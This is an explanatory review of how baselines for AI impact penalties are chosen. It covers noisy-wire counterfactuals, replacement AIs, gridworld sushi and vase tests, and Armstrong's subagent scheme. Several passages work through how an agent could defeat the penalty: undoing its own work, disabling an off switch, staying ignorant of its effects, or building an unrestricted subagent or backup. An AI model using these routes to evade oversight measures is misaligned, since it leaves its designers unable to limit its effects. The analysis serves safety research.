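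Because the wire is noisy, P(not-X) is above zero and the formula can divide by it. Suppose the signal fails once in a million starts, and V follows 30% of failures. Then P(V and not-X) is 0.0000003 and P(not-X) is 0.000001, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.3. The AI has to use the probabilities from before the start, because afterwards it knows that the signal arrived. In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong therefore based the comparison on background knowledge from before the start and banned the AI from drawing conclusions from its own existence.

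Armstrong's earliest version removed a different event, the delivery of the AI's code. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a "master" AI writes the code for a "disciple" AI and sends it down a wire. If the wire fails, the code is erased. The master runs either way, so the penalty covers only what the disciple changes. The master also makes its choice while both outcomes are still possible. It would still have to identify the right event in its own model of the world, but Armstrong thought this much simpler than solving the problems with other ways of defining the comparison.

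A reader of *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* suggested dropping the chance event and having the AI model a world in which an electrical resistor had taken the AI's place. Armstrong would have liked to use something like this, but it seemed to him a lot harder to specify what might have gone differently in the past than what will happen in a future chance event.

### What people do after a failed start

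In the world where the wire fails, people have just seen an event they thought had a one-in-a-million chance. Armstrong and Levinstein expected them to question their probability estimates, and probably to try switching the AI on again. Either reaction spoils the baseline. If the laboratory halts all its projects and investigates its equipment, the baseline includes that upheaval, and an AI is penalised for not causing it.

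The sealed box, a room that hides whether the AI is running, deals with part of this problem. If journalists filmed the AI being switched on, a successful start and a failed one would produce different headlines before the AI had done anything. *Reduced impact AI* describes the room as a source of privacy, where the AI can move around and use whatever tools it needs. After an hour, the designers overwrite the AI's mind and give the room "a vigorous shake" to remove any remaining traces.

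People will be alarmed by a failure or try again only if they know about it. The designers built the AI to get something from it, so if they expect stock tips and receive nothing, or a string of random letters, they will know it failed.

To keep people from being alarmed when the AI stays off, Armstrong adds a more common way for the signal to fail. The signal first reaches a gate, Y, which lets it through 99% of the time. It then goes down the noisy wire, which still fails only once in a million. People can't tell whether the gate or the wire blocked the signal. If they find the AI off, they should be 99.99% confident that the gate did it, and they will react as they would to any one-in-a-hundred mishap. The AI still uses the wire's failure as its baseline, but the people in that baseline now behave normally.

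A 1% chance is also large enough to plan for. The designers could commit in advance to leaving the AI off after a failure, or take out some kind of insurance against one.

This should prevent the alarm, provided no engineer ever tests the gate and the wire separately. It does less to prevent a restart. The designers must accept a real 1% chance of building an AI and never using it, and they must keep their promise to leave it unused if that happens. The gate gives them a reason to make this promise, but no reason to keep it when breaking it would cost almost nothing and might be very profitable.

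If they can keep it, the wire seems unnecessary, at least for an impact penalty. The gate's failure could serve as the baseline, since people already consider it ordinary.

### When the failure is a clue

A failed signal can also be evidence about the rest of the world, and a more common failure helps with this problem too. *Conditioning* on not-X means learning that the signal failed and updating every other belief to match. *Intervening* to set not-X means changing only that event in a causal model, leaving its causes as they were and letting its consequences follow.

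*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds imaginary worlds by intervening. In one example, a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the two numbers. Holtman creates a counterfactual version of the game by putting a six on every side of the red die, which does not affect the green one. By contrast, if we learned that a player in the original game had scored 12, we could infer that the green die had landed on six.

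The failed signal can support a similar inference. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a solar storm on the day of the start, and a storm always blocks the signal and blacks out the city. Without a storm, the city keeps its power, and only ordinary noise in the wire can block the signal. The chance of a blackout in the baseline then depends on the method.

| Chance that noise blocks the signal | Blackout, conditioning on not-X | Blackout, intervening to set not-X |
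|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.01% |

In the middle row, if the signal gets through, there was no storm, so there will be no blackout unless the AI causes one. Conditioning gives a baseline with a 50% chance of a blackout, so an AI that does nothing has a deviation of 0.5. It could reduce this to zero by tossing a coin and blacking out the city if it lands heads. With a wire that fails once in a million times, it would minimize its deviation by causing a blackout almost every time. Intervening avoids this, because a failure that we impose on the model is not evidence about the weather.

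The two methods agree when nothing affects both the signal and the things being compared. This is why clinical trials assign patients to a drug at random, and the unstable gas around the wire has the same purpose. But, as the table shows, even a very unlikely shared cause can dominate if ordinary failures are rarer still. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the AI to be almost certain to start, which makes the problem worse. The distortion is much smaller with the 99% gate, which corresponds to the top row.

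In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that a counterfactual comparison might be better for someone interested in what the AI causes, but they used ordinary conditional probabilities for simplicity.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a more alarming version of the storm, involving an AI that predicts what would follow from given observations. Its users might ask for the solution to a hard problem in a world where dangerous AI is unlikely. But they can specify only what someone would observe in that world, not what is true there, and a superintelligent AI could fake the observations. If the observations are less probable than the existence of a malign superintelligence, the predictor should expect that such a superintelligence is behind them, and should predict what that superintelligence would write.

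To intervene, the AI needs a causal model of the world, and someone has to decide where to change it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a "twin network", a diagram that places the actual and counterfactual worlds side by side. The two worlds share their background causes, so a storm in one would also occur in the other. The paper uses this diagram to model a question-answering AI whose reward comes from the counterfactual world, where nobody reads its answer.

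Even with a perfect intervention, the failed start has consequences. The engineers find the AI off and may switch it on again.

### Starting another one

Suppose the first start fails, and the next morning the engineers start an identical AI. The second AI does whatever the first would have done. The worlds with and without the first AI are then nearly the same, so the first AI's penalty is close to zero whether it makes a few paperclips or takes over the world.

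Armstrong and O'Rourke met this problem in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), in a design for an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions. People usually read the Oracle's answer, and the Oracle then receives no reward. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. The Oracle can therefore earn a reward only by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its prediction.

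They tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was published, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast, so a company on course for 6 would make 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not fall to zero, which was intended, because the network was predicting profits in a world where nobody had seen the forecast.

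Armstrong and O'Rourke warned against asking a second Oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first Oracle might anticipate it. In their example, if the public would then hear a second Oracle predict 6, the first should answer 7.8. If every erased Oracle has a successor that reasons the same way, the only consistent answer is 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The design was supposed to prevent forecasts like this one, which comes true because people believe it.

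The same thing could happen with an impact penalty, and the results could be much worse. A critic of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal argued in a forum post that it allows a bad *equilibrium*, a set of choices that no AI has a reason to change as long as the others keep to theirs. Suppose, as before, that making a few paperclips scores 0.9 on the task and taking over scores 1. The deviation is 0 if the AI does what its replacement would have done and 1 otherwise, and the weight μ is 100. The first AI's total scores are as follows.

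| First AI's choice | Replacement would make a few paperclips | Replacement would take over |
|---|---|---|
| Make a few paperclips | 0.9 | −99.1 |
| Take over | −99 | 1 |

The first AI should be harmless if its replacement would be, but it should take over if the replacement would, and a heavier penalty only strengthens the incentive to take over. The replacement faces the same choice, because a third AI is ready in case the replacement fails to start.

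The critic also considered a different kind of AI as the fallback. If the fallback is safe, the designers could have used it from the beginning. If it isn't, the baseline is a world that the fallback has ruined, and the low-impact AI has a reason to ruin the real world to match. Delaying the replacement may not help either. If it would start three months later, both AIs could prepare a disaster for the fourth month, and the two worlds would still match.

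But the bad equilibrium requires every AI in the line to have a replacement. Suppose the designers commit to stopping after ten attempts. The tenth AI has no replacement, so its baseline contains no AI, and it does best by making a few paperclips. The ninth then compares itself with a harmless tenth, and the same reasoning continues back to the first. In this simple model, any firm limit is enough to prevent the bad equilibrium, but the AIs have to believe in the limit, and a rival company that would build the same system anyway could undermine it.

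Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to stop the AI from taking future restarts into account by adapting a method from *Acausal trade barriers*, a post on Armstrong's work about AIs that cooperate without communicating. In the post's example, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each can make either ten of the item the other wants or one of the item it wants. The two reason identically, so each expects the other to match its choice, and they cooperate for a score of 10 each. The method subtracts from each AI's score the score it could expect if it had never been switched on. Cooperating then scores 0, because the other AI would have made the ten items anyway. Making one item for itself still scores 1, so each AI stops cooperating.

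The subtraction does not obviously help with replacement. If the replacement's behaviour is fixed, every score in a column of the table falls by the same amount, so the better choice stays the same. If the two AIs always choose alike, both score zero whether they make paperclips or take over, so they have no reason to prefer the paperclips. Armstrong and Levinstein left the details of the adaptation for later.

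In his replies to readers of *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong had addressed other cases in which people start a second AI. If they would start it regardless of the first, it is no problem, because it appears in both worlds. If they start it because the first one worked, they should learn of that success only through the first AI's permitted message. A replacement is different because people start it only if the first AI fails.

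An AI might also build its own replacement. *Low impact* describes an agent that makes a backup during one task and then, during the next, judges its impact to be almost zero because the backup would have done the same work. This trick works if the baseline is the agent doing nothing at the latest step, because the backup already exists by then. It fails if the baseline is a failed start, since the agent would never have existed to build the backup, and the backup therefore counts as part of its impact.

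In the discussion under *Acausal trade barriers*, one participant argued that an event is much easier to define than an AI's identity. The noisy wire makes use of this, since the designer can specify one signal on one day. But if that signal fails, another copy of the AI could still run. To exclude replacements, the designer would have to describe a world in which no sufficiently similar AI ever runs, and decide whether "similar" covers next year's version or a competitor's system with the same goal.

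## How the comparison changes as time passes

Even if the designers have decided which event to remove from the baseline, and nobody will start a replacement AI, they may judge the same AI differently after a minute, a month and a decade. Chance differences between the actual world and the baseline grow until they are larger than any effect the AI intended. The intended effects also persist, so comparing the worlds at every step can penalize the AI many times for doing its job once.

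### Small differences that grow

A running computer warms the air around it. Suppose this changes the temperature nearby by a millionth of a degree, and the difference doubles every two days. After 40 days it has doubled 20 times and is about one degree. Weather is the standard example of a chaotic system, which amplifies small differences like this. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, puts the limit of weather prediction at about ten days and argues that even an arbitrarily intelligent AI could not get past a limit set by chaos.

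Small differences can eventually change people's lives. Naiff and Goel imagine someone lifting a finger, which eventually alters the weather and delays a conception by a few seconds, so that a genetically different person is born. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example of a close election, what one voter eats for breakfast determines who wins. A baseline that describes one exact course of events will therefore stop resembling the actual world, whatever the AI does.

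A penalty based on such a baseline becomes useless as time passes. After a year, the measured deviation may be at its maximum whether the AI made a few paperclips or took over. The two plans then receive the same penalty, so, as in the earlier case where even a modest success had a large impact, no penalty weight makes the AI choose to make only a few paperclips.

Lindner and colleagues call the pressure to do nothing an inaction incentive. They thought it would be worst where ordinary actions, such as moving about, have chaotic effects. If only an unusual action, such as firing a weapon, has these effects, the AI can usually do its task without it. Better forecasting makes the problem worse, since the AI foresees more of what its movements will change. Coarse-graining helps only partly, because a storm that arrives on a different day changes even broad variables. *Low impact* describes the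 opposite danger, that an AI which is going to rearrange the atmosphere anyway might as well cause a hurricane where that suits it, or destroy a target with lightning.

Armstrong and Levinstein's rule of counting only predictable effects addresses both problems by comparing forecasts instead of histories. If it rains on 30% of April days in some town, the forecast two months ahead is 30% with or without the AI, so the deviation is zero. An AI that planned to seed the clouds would forecast, say, 60%, a deviation of 0.3. The lightning plan also counts, because an AI that can aim a storm can predict it.

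The rule also removes the motive for a plan described in *Low impact*, in which an AI secretly sets up a weather-control system during its first task so that its later tasks can't disturb the weather. For similar reasons, Lindner and colleagues recommended comparing probabilities, but in 2021 they knew of no working method that did so. Existing methods at the time compared one simulated course of events with another.

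*Low impact* objects that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the world with someone's knowledge of it. Whether this approach would permit releasing a poison without knowing who would be hurt depends on which variables the penalty includes. Each named person's risk might barely change, but the forecast for the total number of poisonings would rise, and a penalty that included this total would register it.

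An AI can still get a lower deviation by not learning what its actions do. Imagine that a lake's fish stocks are as likely to rise as to fall next year, and that the AI doesn't know whether its chemical will help the fish or harm them. Its forecast is 50–50 whether or not it uses the chemical, so the deviation is zero. If it ran a test and found that the chemical was harmful, its forecast of a fall with the chemical might go up to 90%, and using the chemical would then have a deviation of 0.4. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure that repeats the comparison under many sets of facts could detect this problem, provided that those facts include the chemical's effect.

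Comparisons made after the event also weaken over time. If a delivery robot has an accident on Tuesday, investigators can use Tuesday's actual traffic to work out what would have happened without the robot. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines mathematically how much an observed history still affects a counterfactual one. Once this influence is gone, the counterfactual probabilities are the same as in a general forecast that ignores the observations, so a claim about what would have happened only describes what usually happens.

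### The sushi and the vase

Predictable changes also cause problems. Krakovna and colleagues designed a small grid in which a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry person. The belt moves one square each time a robot acts. The robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt.

With a starting-state baseline, the robot has a reason to take the sushi before the person eats it. Once the person has eaten it, nobody can restore the world to its starting state, so the robot is penalized for what the person did. Stopping changes that others cause in order to keep the world close to the baseline is called interference. The problem grows with time, because a robot that ran for ten years would have ten years of other people's changes to prevent or reverse. Naiff and Goel set this baseline aside because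 they did not want that much stagnation in the real world.

An idle baseline removes the robot's motive to stop the person from eating the sushi, since the person also eats it in a world where the robot does nothing. But it creates another motive, which Krakovna and colleagues showed with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt. The robot earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps.

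The problem is easier to see with a simplified penalty of 2 points for each step on which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. In this example, the vase breaks at step 4 if the robot does nothing, and at step 7 if the robot takes it off and later puts it back.

| Plan | Reward | Steps with a difference | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the vase off the belt and stop | 50 | 17 | 34 | 16 |
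| Take it off, collect the reward, then put it back | 50 | 3 | 6 | 44 |

The robot does best by saving the vase and then breaking it. This is called offsetting, which means undoing the results of one's own work to return the world to the baseline. A heavier penalty doesn't help. At 5 points a step, the robot would end with −35 if it left the vase safe and 35 if it broke it. A longer episode widens the gap. Over 200 steps at the original 2 points a step, it would end with −344 if it left the vase safe and 44 if it broke it.

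*Low impact* gives a worse example, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep annual deaths at their old level. Naiff and Goel add that undoing something long afterwards may be especially harmful, because people will have made decisions that depend on it. If an AI has built a bridge, removing it the same afternoon inconveniences hardly anyone, but after a year some people will need it to get to work.

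One way to stop the penalties from accumulating is to penalize only changes in the deviation. Naiff and Goel describe such a penalty, proposed by Charlie Griffin and colleagues (2022). At each step, it subtracts the previous deviation from the new one, with an adjustment for the passage of time. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on how far the final state is from its baseline. Ignoring the time adjustment, the robot would lose 2 points when the two vases first differed and regain them if the difference disappeared. Leaving the vase safe would score 48 and breaking it would score 50, so the robot would still have an incentive to break it, though one that no longer grows with time.

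### Charging once, and looking ahead

The stepwise baseline removes this motive. The robot is penalized for lifting the vase because the world differs from one in which it did nothing at that step. At the next step, the baseline already has the vase off the belt, so leaving it there brings no further penalty. If each move loses the robot 2 points, it scores 48 for stopping and 46 for putting the vase back.

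The comparison has to include the future. When the robot lifts the vase, the vase is still whole in both the actual world and the baseline. The same is true when a robot puts a safe vase onto a moving belt. By the time that vase breaks, two steps later, the baseline contains a broken vase too, so the robot is never penalized for it.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore used rollouts, simulations that run both worlds forward while the robot does nothing. In one simulation the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks, and in the other it stays whole. An earlier method by Alexander Turner and colleagues compared the two simulations at a single future moment, so it could miss anything that happened later. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at all future steps, giving later steps less weight.

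A rollout gives a sensible comparison only if the inaction it simulates is sensible. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot driving on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would crash if the robot did nothing, and the crash would spill the coffee anyway. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that jumps and could land safely, but is penalized for a fall because the rollout freezes it in mid-air. They suggest simulating what the robot would really do next.

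Naiff and Goel noticed that if the robot chooses a whole sequence of actions and compares it with doing nothing throughout, it is again using an idle baseline, but for a shorter time. This gives it a reason to undo its work before the sequence ends. They thought this might be a reasonable compromise, because short-term undoing is often useful and does less damage.

### What the gridworld experiments found

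In experiments published in 2018 and 2019, Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines with three deviation measures. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking one vase counts as much as breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability measures how many options the robot has lost:

deviation = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s), 0)

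Here R(x, s) is how easily the robot can get from x to s. In the main version, it is 0.99 raised to the number of steps needed, so a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90 and an unreachable state has 0. Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, uses a set of goals instead of states. It measures how much the robot's ability to achieve each goal has changed, usually counting gains as well as losses. The experiments tested both measures with and without counting gains.

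The robots learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less during the first 9,000 and not at all after that. The researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that worked best. They scored the behaviour on a scale the robots could not see, where 1 meant ideal behaviour and 0 meant the undesirable behaviour they were testing for. Each result was the average of 20 runs with different random seeds.

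They also reused a puzzle in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it where the robot can still move it. In a fourth test, an off switch would end the episode before the robot reached its goal unless the robot disabled the switch. The table gives the results for relative reachability and attainable utility.

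| Test | Score without a penalty | Starting-state baseline | Idle baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi belt | 0.8 | Took the sushi | Left the sushi | Left the sushi |
| Vase belt | 0.98 | Kept the vase safe | Most versions put the vase back | Kept the vase safe |
| Box | 0 | Took the safe route | Took the safe route | Took the safe route |
| Off switch | Not reported | Left the switch alone | Disabled it if only losses counted | Not tested |

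The robots without a penalty already did well in the sushi test and almost perfectly in the vase test, where the problems came from a badly chosen penalty. The box test was the only one in which a penalty prevented a side effect that the robot would otherwise have caused. The choice of baseline made no difference there, but the choice of deviation measure did. Unreachability failed with all three baselines because moving the box in either direction was irreversible, so both routes got the maximum penalty.

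One version of relative reachability worked with the idle baseline on the vase belt. It counted only states that the robot could no longer reach at all, not states that had become farther away. Taking the vase off the belt was reversible, so it brought no penalty, and the robot had nothing to offset. This version would also give no penalty for damage that the robot could repair, even if it never did.

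In the off-switch test, the result depended on whether the penalty counted gains in options as well as losses. In the idle baseline, the robot gets switched off and can't reach anything. Disabling the switch leaves it with more options, so a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage this. A penalty for any difference does, but it can also discourage improvements that people would want. Krakovna and colleagues noted that this pattern did not hold in another test environment, where an interruption left the robot stuck instead of ending the episode. They had no stepwise result for that environment because it involved randomness, and their method of computing rollouts assumed there was none.

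The researchers presented this work as a proof of concept. They chose the weights using a score that a real designer wouldn't have, and they gave the robots a perfect simulator of what would happen if the robots did nothing. Their exact calculation also requires working out how reachable every state is from every other state, which is impractical for anything much bigger than a small grid.

### When undoing is the right thing to do

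A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out. Krakovna used this example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020, posted as Vika) to argue that removing every incentive for offsetting was a mistake. Once the robot has opened the door, a stepwise baseline includes the open door, so the robot has no reason to close it.

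Rollouts don't solve this. In another of Krakovna's examples, a self-driving car must accelerate to reach its destination and will then keep moving at a constant speed unless it does something. Further along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the car accelerates, the rollout predicts that it will hit the pedestrian. The car receives the penalty immediately, and braking later doesn't reduce it. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and braking might even add to the penalty. With an idle baseline, the car never set off and the pedestrian crossed safely, so braking brings the world closer to the baseline.

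Krakovna's solution was to return to the idle baseline and change the task reward. Instead of earning 50 points for moving the vase, the robot might earn 3 points for each step the vase was safe. With a penalty of 2 points a step, it would gain 1 point for each further step the vase stayed safe, so it would leave the vase alone. It would still close doors, because an open door earns nothing.

Krakovna suggested that designers who can't change how the robot is rewarded could restart the idle baseline each time it earns a reward. The vase robot would then compare the world with one where it did nothing after saving the vase. This method assumes that rewards are rare and that the robot gets them only for completing the task. It still needs rollouts to catch delayed effects.

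Lindner and colleagues considered the problem unsolved and had three objections to relying on the reward to prevent offsetting. First, a reward large enough to prevent it might also lead the robot to ignore the side effects of keeping the task complete. Second, many tasks have no clear finishing point and give rewards along the way. Third, a robot that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. In the vase example, it would lose 10 points if it were switched off ten steps early.

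They suggested using a causal diagram to separate the consequences of completing a task from the steps that led to it. The robot would have no reason to reverse the consequences, such as the vase being whole, but could undo other changes, such as the door being open. This works best for tasks with a definite goal.

*Low impact* had already explained why it is risky to exempt every consequence of success. Suppose an AI's task is to paint all cars pink. We want people to notice that their cars are pink, and we don't want the AI to interfere with their eyesight to stop them noticing. But if the paint consists of self-replicating machines that go on to eat bystanders, those deaths are also a consequence of completing the task.

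The same article considers allowing only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. If the task is to paint a car pink, this rule allows people to notice the car, since they would notice it however it was painted, but forbids paint that replicates, since very few kinds do. But if most ways of shutting down a nuclear power plant released radioactivity, the rule would allow an AI shutting one down to release it too, when we would want the AI to prevent the release.

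### Tied to one course of history

The real world also differs more from the idle baseline the longer the AI runs. If an AI makes useful discoveries in its first year, then ten years later people will have built companies, taken jobs and written books because of them. None of this exists in the idle world. One participant in an online discussion of these baselines complained that such a comparison locks people into a particular history, and in effect requires the AI to achieve its goal without having any impact.

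Even if the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty, a designer must still decide whether the penalty should cover the effects of other people's decisions. An AI penalized for everything people do with its discoveries has a reason to stop them from using those discoveries. If the penalty excludes whatever people decide to do, the AI can avoid it by persuading someone else to cause the damage. The designer would have to distinguish ordinary influence from manipulation, which seems to require the kind of value judgment that a general penalty was meant to avoid.

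The stepwise baseline treats everything the AI has done so far as given, so the comparison is not tied to an old history. Companies that move their baseline forward with each new model do something similar.

### Robots that tie their own hands

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would give something up now to restrict its own later choices. Armstrong showed in *Subagents and impact measures*, a 2020 series of posts, that impact penalties can make an agent dynamically inconsistent.

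In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The attainable utility penalty uses a single goal, reaching a red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within three squares of the red one. A detour takes 46 steps and stays farther away. If a goal loses 10% of its value for each step needed to reach it, the red button is worth 0.48 from seven squares away and 0.73 from three. The robot therefore incurs a penalty for going near the red button, even though it never plans to press it.

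Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for the next few turns. It receives a single small penalty for losing this ability. It can then take the direct route without further penalty, because moving closer to the red button no longer makes it easier to reach. This makes nobody safer, because the robot was never going to move south anyway.

This behaviour arises because the penalty depends on what the robot could do, so the robot can lower the penalty by changing its own abilities. Armstrong found the same behaviour with the starting-state and idle baselines, so the regular resetting of the stepwise baseline is not the cause. A penalty that depends only on what happens in the world does not give the robot this reason to change its abilities.

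The robot can take this further by building a helper. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong imagined a robot that assembles a second robot, or subagent, from parts lying nearby. With a stepwise baseline, the first robot receives no penalty on any turn when it does nothing, so once the subagent is running, the first robot can stay still forever while the subagent acts without restriction.

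The first robot still has to avoid a penalty while building the subagent. Armstrong's solution was to program the subagent to do nothing for its first two turns. During those turns, the first robot can reach the red button as easily as before, so it incurs no penalty. After that, the subagent can act freely. The subagent resembles the backup AI described earlier, except that it doesn't have to do what its builder would have done.

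Rollouts make the trick harder. If the rollout assumes that the robot that built the subagent will follow a particular plan, the subagent can behave well while the robot follows it and do as it pleases once the robot does something else. But if the plan is to do nothing, the subagent can't tell the simulation from reality, because the robot does nothing in both, so the subagent has to keep obeying some restrictions.

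With an idle baseline, the result depends on what the penalty measures. If the first robot is penalized only for becoming more able to reach the red button, it can send an independent subagent past the button without penalty, because the penalty measures how quickly the first robot could get there, and the first robot hasn't moved. This works only if the robot gives up some control over the subagent. If it could shout "go south" and the subagent would obey, the subagent's position would count as part of the robot's own power.

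Relative reachability, which penalises lost options, is harder to evade with a subagent than attainable utility is. Armstrong imagined that the first robot had to give its own legs to the subagent. The robot could then no longer reach the button, and it would be penalised for losing that ability unless the subagent still took its orders. However, Naiff and Goel warn that an agent that gains enough power can do a lot of damage and still keep all its options open.

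The billions of miscellaneous variables in Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal also work with an idle baseline, because they measure changes in the world no matter which robot causes them. But they too fail with a stepwise baseline, because the comparison covers only what the first robot does at each step, and that robot is doing nothing.

Armstrong worked out these schemes by hand for a toy grid, and no agent in the examples discovered one by itself. A realistic penalty might use many goals, each constraining the subagent. Armstrong replied that a powerful AI would have far more ways to satisfy those constraints than a robot on a grid, and that it would only need to lower its penalty, not eliminate it.

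### What later work has added

The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for two properties: it avoids penalizing an agent repeatedly for one action, and it gives no penalty for doing nothing. Armstrong's subagent exploits the second property.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, applied a similar comparison to insurance. Before an AI agent takes an action with outside consequences, such as making a payment, the system compares the action's risk of loss with that of a safer alternative, which a contract fixes in advance. For example, the agent could save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or prepare an invoice payment for someone to approve instead of making it. The extra risk uses up part of the agent's limited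 budget. If the budget is too small, the system blocks the action, replaces it with the safer one or asks a person.

This comparison avoids some of the problems with using inaction as the baseline. Saving a draft is a better-defined alternative than doing nothing, and the comparison assumes that the agent will then follow a specified plan, so a robot in mid-jump could be allowed to land. The agent gets no credit for reducing risk, which removes one motive for undoing its work.

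Chen also proved that an agent can't save money by splitting an action into smaller ones, as long as they all fall within the same contractual boundary. Each charge is the increase in a function of the agent's total exposure. If that function is the square of the exposure, a single payment that raises the exposure from 0 to 10 costs 100. Two payments of 5 cost 25 and 75, which also add up to 100. The proof assumes that the insurer can observe the total exposure and that this total captures everything about the agent's past actions that affects the risk. An agent that acts through a proxy may escape the boundary, so the contract has to group related agents. Armstrong's subagent would be a difficult case, because its builder deliberately gives up control of it.

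In 2026, Marklund and colleagues proposed letting both worlds develop and comparing their total value. They model the world without an agent separately, instead of treating it as one where an agent keeps choosing to do nothing. Each moment counts for slightly less than the one before. If the reduction is 1% a step, an event 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as one now, and an event 500 steps from now counts less than 1% as much.

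Chance differences matter in this comparison only if they make the expected future better or worse. If people value a vase that the agent has saved, the agent has no reason to break it, because every further step with the vase intact adds to the total value. The agent also doesn't have to keep history on the course it would have taken without the agent, as long as the new course is at least as good. But someone has to know what people value to calculate the total, and impact penalties were supposed to make that unnecessary.

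## When the world without the AI is the wrong standard

Armstrong and Levinstein started from the premise that an AI nobody turns on has very little impact. If a running AI leaves the world much as it would have been without the AI, we can conclude that the AI is safe only if that world is itself acceptable. This assumption is reasonable when the AI is working near a vase in a quiet office, but not when it controls a car already moving at speed or when a dam above a city is about to burst.

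Armstrong and Levinstein conceded part of this. They wrote that people want a low negative impact, but specifying that would bring back the unfinished list.

### When doing nothing causes the crash

Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should describe a safe way for the system to behave. Standing still is safe for a cleaning robot, but not for a system that has to keep acting, such as one driving on a highway. This is why the car in the earlier winding-road example is not penalized for spilled coffee.

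An unsafe baseline can cause worse problems than leaving spilled coffee unpenalized. Suppose the car is approaching a bend and will leave the road if it does nothing. The crash counts as 20 units of change and the spilled coffee as 1. The car earns 10 points for arriving, or 11 if it takes the bend fast, which spills the coffee.

| What the car does | Reward | Total if every difference counts | Total if only losses count |
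|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the bend slowly | 10 | 10 − 21 = −11 | 10 |
| Takes the bend fast and spills the coffee | 11 | 11 − 20 = −9 | 11 |
| Does nothing and crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty counts every difference from the world without the AI, the car does best by crashing, because it would have crashed in that world. The worse the crash would be, the bigger the penalty for avoiding it. If the penalty counts only losses, the car stays on the road but has no reason to protect the coffee.

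This problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, because it arises at every moment of the drive. An idle baseline can fail too. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, so doing nothing from the start means letting go of the wheel at speed. A no-deployment baseline handles this case better, since the human would have kept driving and the coffee would not have spilled.

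Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe default policy for such tasks, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Krakovna and colleagues proposed such a policy for the car, "follow the road", which works because someone already knows what good driving looks like.

An unsafe default is more dangerous where small actions can have large later effects, because penalizing those effects creates the inaction incentive described earlier. A cleaning robot that does nothing is useless but harmless. On an icy road, a slight turn of the wheel can greatly change what happens next, so the same penalty discourages a self-driving car from steering, even to avoid a crash.

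Lindner and colleagues conclude that the deviation measure has to distinguish harmless changes in the weather from a hurricane, which means judging how good or bad a change is.

They illustrate the need for such judgments with an AI that runs a chemical plant. The baseline is a plant that isn't operating, and the penalty depends on the mass of waste released. Suppose one reaction earns 10 points a day and releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste, while another earns the same and releases 5 tonnes of oxygen. The AI prefers the toxic reaction to the oxygen one at any penalty weight, and raising the penalty above 5 points a tonne only makes it shut the plant. A penalty on all change would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

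### Worlds already heading for disaster

Suppose the dam above the city has a 90% chance of bursting this week if the AI stays off. To apply Armstrong and Levinstein's largest-gap measure, R, assume only two outcomes are possible.

| The AI's plan | Chance that the dam bursts | R |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the dam alone | 0.9 | 0 |
| Blow up the dam | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Repair the dam | 0 | 0.9 |

The AI's penalty for repairing the dam is nine times its penalty for blowing it up. If the dam were certain to burst anyway, blowing it up would bring no penalty. The full proposal uses millions of variables, and an explosion would change some of them, such as the hour of the flood. But the destruction of the city, which is why the dam matters, would add little or nothing to the penalty.

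Counting only losses would remove the penalty for the repair. The demolition would still cost only 0.1.

The penalty can block a rescue even when people ask for one, so it isn't enough for a defender to reply that an AI with a narrow task shouldn't repair dams unless asked. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined asking a low-impact AI to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, and concluded that it would refuse. One way around this is to exempt the AI's message from the penalty. Another is to use two AIs that each supply one of the laser's two coordinates.

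The designers make Alice's goals depend only on worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds, the laser misses because it lacks Bob's coordinate, so Alice's answer changes almost nothing and brings almost no penalty. Bob's goals likewise depend only on worlds in which Alice is off. Both are actually running, so the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is active.

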